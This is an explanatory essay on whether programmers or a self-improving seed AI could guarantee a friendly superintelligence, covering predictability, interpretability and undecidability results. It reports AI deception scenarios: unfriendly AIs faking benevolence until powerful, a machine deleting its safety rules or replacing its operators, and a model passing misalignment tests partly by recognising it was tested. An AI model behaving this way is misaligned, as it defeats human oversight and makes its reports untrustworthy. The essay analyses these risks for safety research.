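# Guaranteeing a Friendly Superintelligence: Human Programmers or a Seed AI

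## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual task. Since the mid-twentieth century, a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked how its makers could be sure that it would act for people's benefit once it could outthink them. One of two recurring answers is for human programmers to write the machine's code, or at least check it, and vouch for the result. The other is for people to build an AI of roughly human ability that is friendly towards them, and rely on it to stay friendly while it improves itself into something far more capable.

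The question has no single author. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), traces the surrounding ideas through 130 years of essays, plays, novels and lectures, starting with Samuel Butler's worry in 1863 that machines would replace people as the dominant power on Earth. It describes how the ideas changed gradually as they passed from person to person. Much of the argument about the two answers took place between about 2001 and 2010, on mailing lists, in papers from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and in replies to those papers. The Extropians mailing list, started in 1991, had by then hosted hundreds of discussions of such matters, and some of its ideas reappeared in the public writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky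 and Ben Goertzel.

### Good's argument

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician Irving John Good (1965). It defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". "Superintelligence" is the later word for the same thing. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, and those machines can design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

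Later writers took up Good's intelligence explosion more readily than his condition that the machine be docile. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with Good's idea of machines smart enough to make themselves smarter. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes Good's passage but stops just before the words about docility. Yet the condition is the difficult part, because Good wanted the machine itself to supply the means of control, and people would have to trust its answer before they had any independent control over it. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) did quote the condition in *Technological Singularity*, but thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

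Good saw that the machine could turn out badly. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative. He considered more than one remedy over the years, as lukeprog records. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he warned against relying on the power switch, since a machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots, and he advised people to watch the machines' "motivation" as they would a politician's. By 1982 he would not rule out building the machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of philosophy, including those that stood in the way of designing an ethical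 machine. That approach would hand ethical work that people have not finished to a machine whose own aims nobody has yet settled, whereas giving the machine its aim in advance leaves the work with people.

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because people already had an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. If Good was right, AI will pass through the human level quickly, and people who plan to examine an AI at that stage may not have long to do it.

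### Seed AI, friendliness and successors

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described two ways a machine might get better. He imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. If the machine was selfish and did not want to design its own replacement, he suggested, people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

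Self-modification is any change that an AI makes to its own code, parameters or goals. A successor is the later system that an AI turns itself into or builds, so the term covers both of Good's routes. The problem of goal preservation is whether the successor has the same goals as the original AI. It hardly matters here whether the original is still running.

A seed AI is an AI that its makers intend for growth of this kind. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design study for the Singularity Institute, defines the term by self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. "Recursive" means that each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one. A seed AI can grow far beyond what its programmers wrote, whereas an ordinary program changes only when they change it. The seed need not start with human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky thought it prudent to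 assume that a self-modifying system without general intelligence could already set off open-ended growth. He was much less confident that friendliness could survive such a start. If the initial system was stupid enough, he was not sure that any amount of programming or training would produce lasting structures, which is one reason to want a seed of about human level.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns what the AI does and leaves open how it works inside, so a friendly AI need not have a copy of the human instinct for friendship. The definition applies at every level of ability above that threshold, including levels far beyond the human, so Yudkowsky excluded any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing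 something false. He wrote that such a method might work well for a time and would then fail utterly.

Yudkowsky conceded that twenty futurists asked which behaviour counts as friendly would give twenty answers, and that even killing a person has hard cases, such as a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it. But he argued that the central cases are clear enough, and that programmers have at least one definite target as long as 95% of the world's population agree that an AI wiping out the human species would be a bad thing. That is enough to make sense of the question of who could guarantee friendliness, but it falls well short of a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. MIRI gives the example of a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness, which might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest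 sitting quietly in jars.

### The two proposals

The appeal of trusting code is that people can read it before they run it. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox count this as an advantage that an AI engineered from scratch has over a human being. The AI can show its source code to others, who can review it for trustworthiness, while a human has no source code to show. Programmers who reserve the right to write or review everything can also refuse to start a program they do not understand, and the people who will live with the consequences still decide what counts as friendly.

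This proposal is easy to confuse with a weaker one, in which programmers leave the machine's goals alone and add rules to block harmful actions. MIRI expects such rules to fail because they pit human design skill against a superintelligence. The machine would treat a rule as an obstacle, and might delete the code that contains it or build new machines without it. If programmers put friendliness into the goals themselves, the machine has no motive to remove it, though the programmers still have to get the goals right.

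The case for the seed AI begins with programmer error, which Yudkowsky regarded as nearly certain. One of the assumptions he thought it safest to plan for was that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes. Unlike a toaster oven, which burns bread as blindly as it toasts it, a seed AI could examine its own source code and remove a preconception that its programmers had left there without noticing. Its ability to do this would improve as it grew, while the programmers' ability would stay the same. On this view, a friendly AI also wouldn't need guarding against itself, because it would recognize that putting unfriendly goals into its own goal system was an unfriendly act.

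Human programmers write the seed AI, so they have a role in both proposals. The dispute is about how far their guarantee of friendliness must extend. Yampolskiy and Fox combine the two proposals. They want researchers to build systems with human-friendly values that the systems "provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement", and they suggest that an AI with improved intelligence might find a way to formally prove its own benevolence. They also warn that if an AI's ability to deceive outpaces its ability to give signs of benevolence that people can verify, the appearance of benevolence does more harm than good.

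### What someone would have to vouch for

A promise that "the AI" will be friendly could refer to the seed AI, the finished superintelligence, or the process that turns the first into the second. Arguments about guarantees often become confused because one side means the seed and the other means the finished system.

People would have to live with the finished superintelligence, so if they had a sound assurance that it was friendly, they would need no other. But Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, so on his argument people will not have designed the finished one. He asked who he was to guess what principles the machines would use. Anyone who vouches for the finished machine by inspecting it has to understand the work of a designer more capable than themselves.

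The seed is much easier to examine, because people built it, its abilities are comparable to theirs, and they can test it. But MIRI points out that weak AIs with many different motivations could all serve their goals better by faking benevolence until they became powerful. We would therefore expect both a friendly AI and a patient, unfriendly one to behave well in tests. Even a perfect assurance about the seed also applies only to a system that will soon have rewritten itself.

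Vouching for the process means claiming that each change preserves whatever friendliness was there before. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that the AI would redesign itself rapidly and without human input, and that it might reach superintelligence within weeks or hours. They should also assume that its friendliness would have to survive drastic changes in its intelligence, its view of the world and its philosophy. The first version to surpass the human level would have to do so without a single unrecoverable error. Even a seed with excellent goals could fail this standard by making a mistake while rewriting itself. Because a process that preserved good goals would also preserve bad ones, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to correct its goals as well as keep them.

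If the seed is friendly and every change preserves friendliness, the finished superintelligence is friendly, and nobody needs to examine it separately or even be able to read its code. The objection that people cannot understand a mind far beyond their own, whatever its merits, therefore bears directly only on a guarantee that relies on examining the finished system. Programmers might still vouch for the seed and for the rules under which it may change. The seed-AI proposal also needs a friendly seed and rules that preserve friendliness, but it leaves the AI to apply those rules.

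### How strong a guarantee

"Guarantee" can mean a mathematical proof. Among thirteen dinner guests, at least two must have been born in the same month, because there are only twelve months. This is certain as long as each guest has exactly one birth month, but the proof does not cover whether the guests will tell the truth about their birthdays. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, offers this kind of certainty about software, given assumptions about the hardware and the outside world.

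In a weaker sense, a guarantee is a high probability. Someone who buys one ticket in a fair lottery with ten million tickets and a single jackpot can plan on not winning, and will be wrong once in ten million times. That probability can be calculated from how the lottery works, while others, such as the failure rate of a mass-produced part, come from long records. A first superintelligence would have no such record and there is no known mechanism from which to calculate the odds, so any probability given for its friendliness is a personal estimate.

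Most of what people rely on every day has neither a proof nor a precise probability behind it. They drive over a bridge because engineers designed it with a wide margin and similar bridges have stood. Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to illustrate the kind of caution he wanted. A cautious planner assumes that half the expected number of drivers will turn up when estimating revenue, but that ten times the expected number will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, when designing the structure. Yudkowsky likewise wanted friendliness robust enough to survive radiation flipping bits in the hardware and any number of programming errors.

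Participants in the debate have asked for guarantees of different strengths. Yampolskiy and Fox would prefer mathematically provable safety. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that nothing in this world is perfectly safe, and claimed only that trying very hard to develop friendly AI was safer than any other course, including not trying. An argument that proof is impossible would count heavily against the first position but hardly affect the second. Relying on ordinary engineering confidence is also a problem here, because engineers learned how wide to make their margins partly from bridges that fell down, and a project that must avoid even one unrecoverable error cannot learn from its worst failures in that way.

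### Written code and trained networks

Most of the argument from 2001 onwards assumed an AI whose source code a person, or the AI itself, could read. The purpose of such a program may be clear from its code. For example, a thermostat program might contain one line that turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and another that turns on the heating at 72, and anyone who reads the two lines knows what the device is for.

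Today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks, and the network itself contains no such lines. It turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations that use numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of these, and some have more than a trillion. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the general layout of the network, but nobody writes the parameters. If a network learned to behave like the thermostat, a reader might not be able to pick out the two temperatures anywhere in it.

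Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry and learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, so teaching it would resemble teaching a child. In a note to his earlier paper, he observed that reinforcement was liable to produce decisions whose logic the machine's designers and programmers did not fully understand, and that people would tend to credit the machine with such judgements.

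The human programmers in the first proposal now work differently too. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code that goes into building the next models. Programmers there spend less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing it, so any guarantee they give increasingly has to come from checking. To check the whole system, they have to read the programs that train and run the model and also inspect its learned parameters, which requires methods for working out what patterns in those numbers do. Reading the programs alone could show that a laboratory trained its model exactly as it intended, but not what goals the model had learned.

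The seed-AI proposal faces the same difficulty. A trained network that set out to improve itself could rewrite its training program much as a human programmer would, or it could alter its own parameters. But access to those parameters would not be enough for it to understand what they do, just as it is not enough for the people who trained it. When Yudkowsky described a seed AI that spots and removes a preconception in its source code, he assumed that the preconception was somewhere the AI could find it.

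## Can people know what a more intelligent machine will do?

The claim that people cannot vouch for a mind far beyond their own rests on a short argument, which is easier to judge one step at a time:

1. To guarantee that a machine will be friendly, a person must know what it will do.
2. To know what it will do, the person must predict or understand its thinking.
3. Nobody can predict or fully understand the thinking of a mind far beyond their own.
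4. Therefore no human being can guarantee that a superintelligence will be friendly.

The first three statements do entail the fourth, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

### Premise 3: minds beyond our own

Vinge arrived at premise 3 through writing fiction. He had an idea for a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the science-fiction editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." GreaterWrong's *Vinge’s Law* quotes Vinge's account and adds Yudkowsky's general rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author would have to be as smart as such a character to know what it would think.

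Fiction writers can cheat by planting the hero's tools in an early chapter, choosing only puzzles that the hero can solve, or declaring that a plan worked. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the writer months to compose. These tricks make a character look quicker than the writer, but they are of limited help in creating one who thinks better.

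Vinge drew the same distinction for machines. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours running at enormous speed, and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that, which he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. Premise 3 is much more plausible for the strong kind. People could in principle follow the reasoning of a merely fast mind if they had a record of it and enough time, although the machine could have acted long before they finished reading.

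*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the novelist's difficulty into a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person can then make the same decisions by following those predictions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

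The proof covers less than its title suggests. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even when its final goals are known. Predicting a machine's actions correctly nine times in ten, or foreseeing only that it will never do one particular thing, does not require matching its intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance and that people can often foresee an overall result, but he still concludes that unpredictability rules out AI that is 100% safe. To draw that conclusion from the proof, he needs something like premise 1, because the proof concerns particular actions and does not establish whether safety depends on knowing them.

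Someone can also make the same decisions as a machine without being as smart as it is. In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader points out that a person could work through all the computations of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with pen and paper and so predict every move without being any good at chess. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this by ruling out machine aid, and it also excludes games simple enough for perfect play, such as noughts and crosses. The pen-and-paper method is of little practical use, because it would take far too long by hand, and anyone who ran a copy of a superintelligence on a computer to predict it would already be running a superintelligence.

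Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, treats superintelligence as unpredictable by definition. People would build a seed AI to think thoughts they cannot, so Cortese considers it contradictory for them to also want an accurate forecast of those thoughts. Cortese proposes to keep any mind from getting far ahead of the others. A seed AI would improve itself in increments, and after each one it would have to raise human intelligence to about its own level and confirm the match with a test before continuing. Cortese presents this as a way to avoid needing goals that survive repeated self-modification. But the AI would have to keep treating the human upgrade as compulsory, and that goal would itself have to survive. Cortese also concedes that an AI can rewrite its software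 far more easily than anyone can alter a human nervous system.

In any case, unpredictable discoveries are weak evidence of unpredictable conduct. A mathematician's colleagues may be quite sure that she will not try to kill them, even though nobody can say which theorem she will prove next. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's related point that people will create the first superintelligences and may be able to influence their values, which will largely determine what the world looks like afterwards. Bostrom's argument depends on people knowing which values they have put in.

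### Premise 1: Kasparov's next move

Yudkowsky answers premise 1 with a chess example. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any given position, he would guess the move that looked best to him, whichever man was playing. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and believes Kasparov is good enough to achieve it.

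His other example is a friend driving a passenger to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict which way the friend will go at any junction, but is confident of arriving. This is because the passenger believes that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of knowledge. The more intelligent people think a program is, the less sure they are of its exact actions and the more sure they are of the final result. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a human player gives each a probability of 5%. An imaginary machine called RandomBlue picks its move at random with the same probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A player who knows enough chess to think some moves unlikely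 should conclude that a strange move from Deep Blue is probably a sign that it has found something the player missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move.

Knowing the outcome is different from knowing the criterion by which a machine chooses its actions. The onlooker at Kasparov's game against Mr. G knows both, because Kasparov is so much the stronger player. Deep Blue's builders knew only the criterion when it played Kasparov in 1997. Murray Campbell, the team's AI expert, told Scientific American, in *20 Years after Deep Blue*, that he had thought a draw the most likely result and still expected one going into the final game. Deep Blue won the match. Campbell could not have named its moves in advance either, because it searched between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. But he knew that it chose them by putting a value on the positions it could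 reach and looking for the best move.

Yudkowsky and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee the final outcome of an agent's dealings with the world, but that people may be able to guarantee what the agent is trying to do, given its knowledge. A guarantee of friendliness, they say, would have to be of the second kind. Inspecting Deep Blue could not establish that it would beat Kasparov, but it might reveal that the program searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. They think such assurances could be strong, because the chip that runs the code is almost perfectly deterministic, unlike the world outside it.

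If they are right, premise 1 is too strong. People do not need to know what a superintelligence will do if they know what criterion it will use to choose its actions and have reason to think it competent. Even then, a machine with good aims could still make a disastrous mistake.

### Premise 2: following the thinking

Chess programs also count against premise 2. If a program chooses only among legal moves, its designer can be sure that it will never move a bishop along a row, however deeply it searches. The designer has to understand the part that limits the program to legal moves, but need not follow the reasoning behind any particular move.

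Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for an AI contest run by Open Philanthropy, argue that no such assurance is possible for the safety of a highly intelligent system. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated. A procedure for predicting whether an AI will choose something harmful would have to be simpler than the AI, since otherwise the procedure might be another dangerous intelligence. But a sufficiently intelligent AI could then run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that no such procedure can exist.

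Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument rules out only certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, and one of them can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. The argument therefore still allows a guarantee in the sense of a high probability, but they would want proof that its error stays within a fixed margin, and they know of no method for proving this. They also cite a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system, and infer that a controller for a superintelligence might need to be about as complex as the superintelligence, and just as hard to trust.

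Even as a claim about certainty, the argument seems too strong. A chess program could, without paradox, predict with certainty that it will choose a legal move before it starts searching for which one. If the assumption is right, no system can predict the whole result of its deliberation with certainty, but designers may be able to fix some features of the result beforehand. Harm is much harder to rule out than illegal moves, however, because it depends on what happens in the world after the action, whereas anyone can check a chess move against a short rulebook.

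### Where the chess comparison gives out

Campbell pointed out that chess has well-defined rules, moves and goals, and that both players can see everything relevant. A few lines of code can check whether a position is checkmate. Nobody has a comparable test for friendliness, and Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". If people know that a very capable machine is pursuing that goal, they can predict the result only as far as they know what the machine counts as better.

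Knowing a machine's criterion also helps people predict its choices only if the machine uses it. According to one of Deep Blue's designers, whose account appears in The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, a glitch in the first game stopped the program from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one, which Kasparov mistook for deep strategy. The programmers could not have predicted that move from what they knew about how Deep Blue chose. They were able to fix the bug before the second game because they knew what the program should have done.

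Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this difficulty also affects any attempt to predict an AI from its utility function, the ranking of outcomes that its choices are supposed to follow. If the function is only a summary of how the system behaves, nobody can know it without first predicting the behaviour. If the system learns the function in training, its makers cannot be sure which one it has learned. A robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth may have learned to solve labyrinths, or it may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it might start painting the ground if it got some red paint. They grant that knowing a function built in by hand would solve the problem, but regard that as a technological fantasy because the most promising systems have no such function.

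Experiments by the AI company Anthropic in 2026 support them on learned goals. The company trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its own tests for harmful behaviour. The model's score on that test improved, but it did no better on separate audits that the training had not covered. Although the researchers knew what they had rewarded, the model learned something narrower than they wanted. Training on documents about the company's principles for the model, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, carried over much better. So what people choose to train on matters, but they have to find out afterwards what the model has learned.

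Predicting that a machine will succeed also leaves out side effects. The passenger on the way to the airport can predict the arrival, but not whether the friend will speed through a school zone to get there. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. The chess example doesn't show this problem, because only the result of the game matters and sacrificing a queen hurts nobody. A properly friendly criterion would count side effects as well, but it would then have to include everything people care about, which again requires an exact definition that we lack. Omissions from the criterion matter more when the machine is highly intelligent. By the reasoning about Deep Blue and RandomBlue, a surprising action by a superintelligence is a sign that it has found an unusually good way of satisfying its criterion,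 which is good for people only if the criterion leaves out nothing important.

### Size and intelligence

Even a system that isn't intelligent can be too complex for one person to understand. A large operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody understands all of it. Engineers handle this by dividing the program into modules. One team writes the part that stores files, another writes the part that draws windows, and each team tells the others what its module does so that they don't have to read its code. People may therefore be able to understand a system together even when no single person can.

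Modules can interact in ways that no team foresaw, and a module may not do quite what its programmers believe. In April 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #163* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Large teams of engineers had worked on these programs for decades. Their methods gave them enough confidence for ordinary use, but nothing close to a guarantee against an intelligent adversary. AI can also extend what people can check, as when Anthropic gave cybersecurity companies access to the model so that they could repair the flaws.

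A team's shared understanding of a program depends on somebody having understood each part. If nobody has understood a module, dividing up the program only hides that fact. In *Build to Last*, the programmer and teacher Jeremy Howard (2025) worries that this understanding is being lost. He describes chief executives boasting that their teams generate 10,000 lines of AI-written code a day, while developers abandon the practices that lead to understanding.

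Extra people and time would help people understand a superintelligence that was merely fast or merely large, but would help much less with one that thought more deeply than humans can. Vinge's dog gains nothing from a thousand years of thinking, and a thousand dogs would probably do no better. If a superintelligence's plan depended on an idea that no human could grasp, dividing the plan among a large team would help only if someone could break the idea into steps that people can check.

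### What researchers can see inside trained networks

Trained networks do not come in modules with known purposes, which limits the earlier reply about chess. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's website If Anyone Builds It, Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares making one to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, and in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the researcher Martin Wattenberg compares it to growing a tomato.

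Researchers know every arithmetic operation a network performs, but arithmetic is the wrong level for explaining what the network does, much as quantum physics is the wrong level for explaining how a car's differential lets one wheel turn faster than the other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the right level by working out what the numbers inside a network represent and how they combine.

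In late 2024, researchers at the laboratory Transluce corrected a small language model that said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, a common error in models of the time. They had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside the model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model which number was bigger, some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that anyone could have fixed the same fault in a five-line program without months of research.

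Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a 2023 breakthrough that let researchers match combinations of neurons to concepts, and the problems that emerged over the next two years. Different teams mapped the same AI and got different results. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, its leading method of this type. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites that decision in arguing that the whole effort to reverse-engineer networks is based on a mistake.

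More modest uses of interpretability have done better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of Anthropic's misalignment tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on Google DeepMind's change of approach, recounts how researchers used interpretability to trace this perfect score partly to the model recognising that it was being tested. An auditor who looked only at the answers would have credited the model with a better criterion than it had. By mid-2026, auditors also had natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* recommends using them in audits before release to generate hypotheses, which then need independent checking.

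A more ambitious claim came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons more or less arbitrarily, but Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls this a solid contribution, but warns that the apparent leap from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable compares different things. He doesn't expect the work to solve interpretability soon. Knowing the main job of most neurons makes it possible to interpret the network, but someone still has to do the interpreting to learn what the network is aiming at.

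Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what complete success would make possible. Developers could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceit, and could watch it work through something close to a perfect brain scan. They would then know a trained network's criterion about as well as Campbell knew Deep Blue's, though the essay says the field is very far from that point. Current methods also depend on people recognising what they find. The Transluce researchers could label an activation "Bible verses" because they already knew what Bible verses were, but a superintelligence may well use concepts that nobody has a word for.

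## What undecidability theorems say about checking such code

Unlike a person reviewing code, a mechanical checker would not need to understand a program to report whether it was friendly. Some computer scientists argue that theorems about the limits of computation rule out such a checker, and that nobody can therefore guarantee a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the problem affects the seed-AI proposal as much as the proposal to rely on human programmers, because the seed AI would have to check its own successors.

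### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten and stops at zero, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. Running a program is not a reliable way to tell which it will do, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. It would be useful to have a checker that could read any program and its input and always correctly determine whether the program will stop.

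In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker reports. The program would loop forever if the checker reported that it will stop, and stop if the checker reported that it will run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no program can finish and give the right yes-or-no answer in every case, and the halting problem is the standard example.

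Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The exact condition, given in East Carolina University's course notes *Rice's Theorem*, is that two programs that stop on the same inputs with the same outputs must either both have the property or both lack it. Friendliness is mainly a matter of what a program does, while facts about the code itself are often easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting.

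### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues based an argument about AI on the halting problem. They assumed, in the programmers' favour, that people had already defined harm exactly in a programming language. They then asked whether a checker could read any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.

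Take any program T and suppose that somebody wants to know whether it stops. Write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T.
2. Do something that harms people.

T is a calculation with no connection to the outside world, so the first instruction harms nobody. The second instruction does harm, but the computer reaches it only if T stops. A checker that correctly classified every program as harmful or harmless would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A universal friendliness checker is impossible for the same reason.

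Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They assumed it could run any program, on data as complicated as the state of the world, so predicting whether it will do harm would mean predicting what arbitrary programs will do.

### One program or every program

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) accepted the proof but rejected this conclusion. In their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), they point out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that every checker misjudges some program, but not that there is a program whose safety nobody can prove.

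Engineers could design a superintelligence that is able to run any program but runs only the kinds it needs. As CSER notes, a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, which are Turing machines (very simple abstract computers) that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. No general procedure can identify them, and in 2016 about 40 machines with only five working states were still unresolved. In 2024 members of the online Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines, with a computer-checked proof that the record holder is a machine found in 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps. They proved this about particular machines even though the general problem is undecidable. But the difficulty rises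 steeply with size, since one six-state machine runs for more than 10^36534 steps before stopping.

Some individual programs may also be safe without anyone being able to prove it. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Gumbau Mezquita infers that these include statements about the safety of particular systems. This is a bigger problem for someone who must check an arbitrary program than for someone who can discard a program and write one that is easier to reason about. Programmers can write useful software because they develop a program together with their understanding of why it works. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Design, Implement and Verify* observes that Rice's theorem would otherwise seem to rule out all useful software.

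This reply works less well for trained networks, because nobody writes their parameters and developers have to check the networks after training. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on how hard such checking can be. For one common type of network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so with every known method the work can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. Großmann notes that these results concern the worst case, so a particular network or property may still be easy to verify.

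A real computer has finite memory, which in principle removes the undecidability. Without new input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. A checker could wait to see which happens, but 300 bits of memory already allow about 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no procedure can settle such questions for finite machines of every size at once, which matters for an AI that keeps expanding its hardware.

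Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that Rice's theorem applies to containment, because two programs with identical outputs can differ in safety. One of them might write a secret into its memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer, and anybody watching the memory could read the secret. The programs can also differ in speed, and a correct decision does not make a driverless bus safer if the bus needs it within a second and it arrives too late. This objection gives programmers little comfort, because Fox concludes only that the question is open and still expects containment to be undecidable.

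Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues on many grounds, including undecidability, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He complains that researchers work on control though no one has shown that the problem is solvable, whereas computer scientists normally check first that a problem is not unsolvable. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. But he concedes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs", so it cannot support a conclusion about every AI that people might deliberately design. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute.

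### Legg's theorem on prediction

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) found a different limit on what people can prove about powerful machines. He studied programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor guesses each digit from the ones before it, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data. He measured the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program that writes it. The sequence 010101… has low complexity because a very short program can write it.

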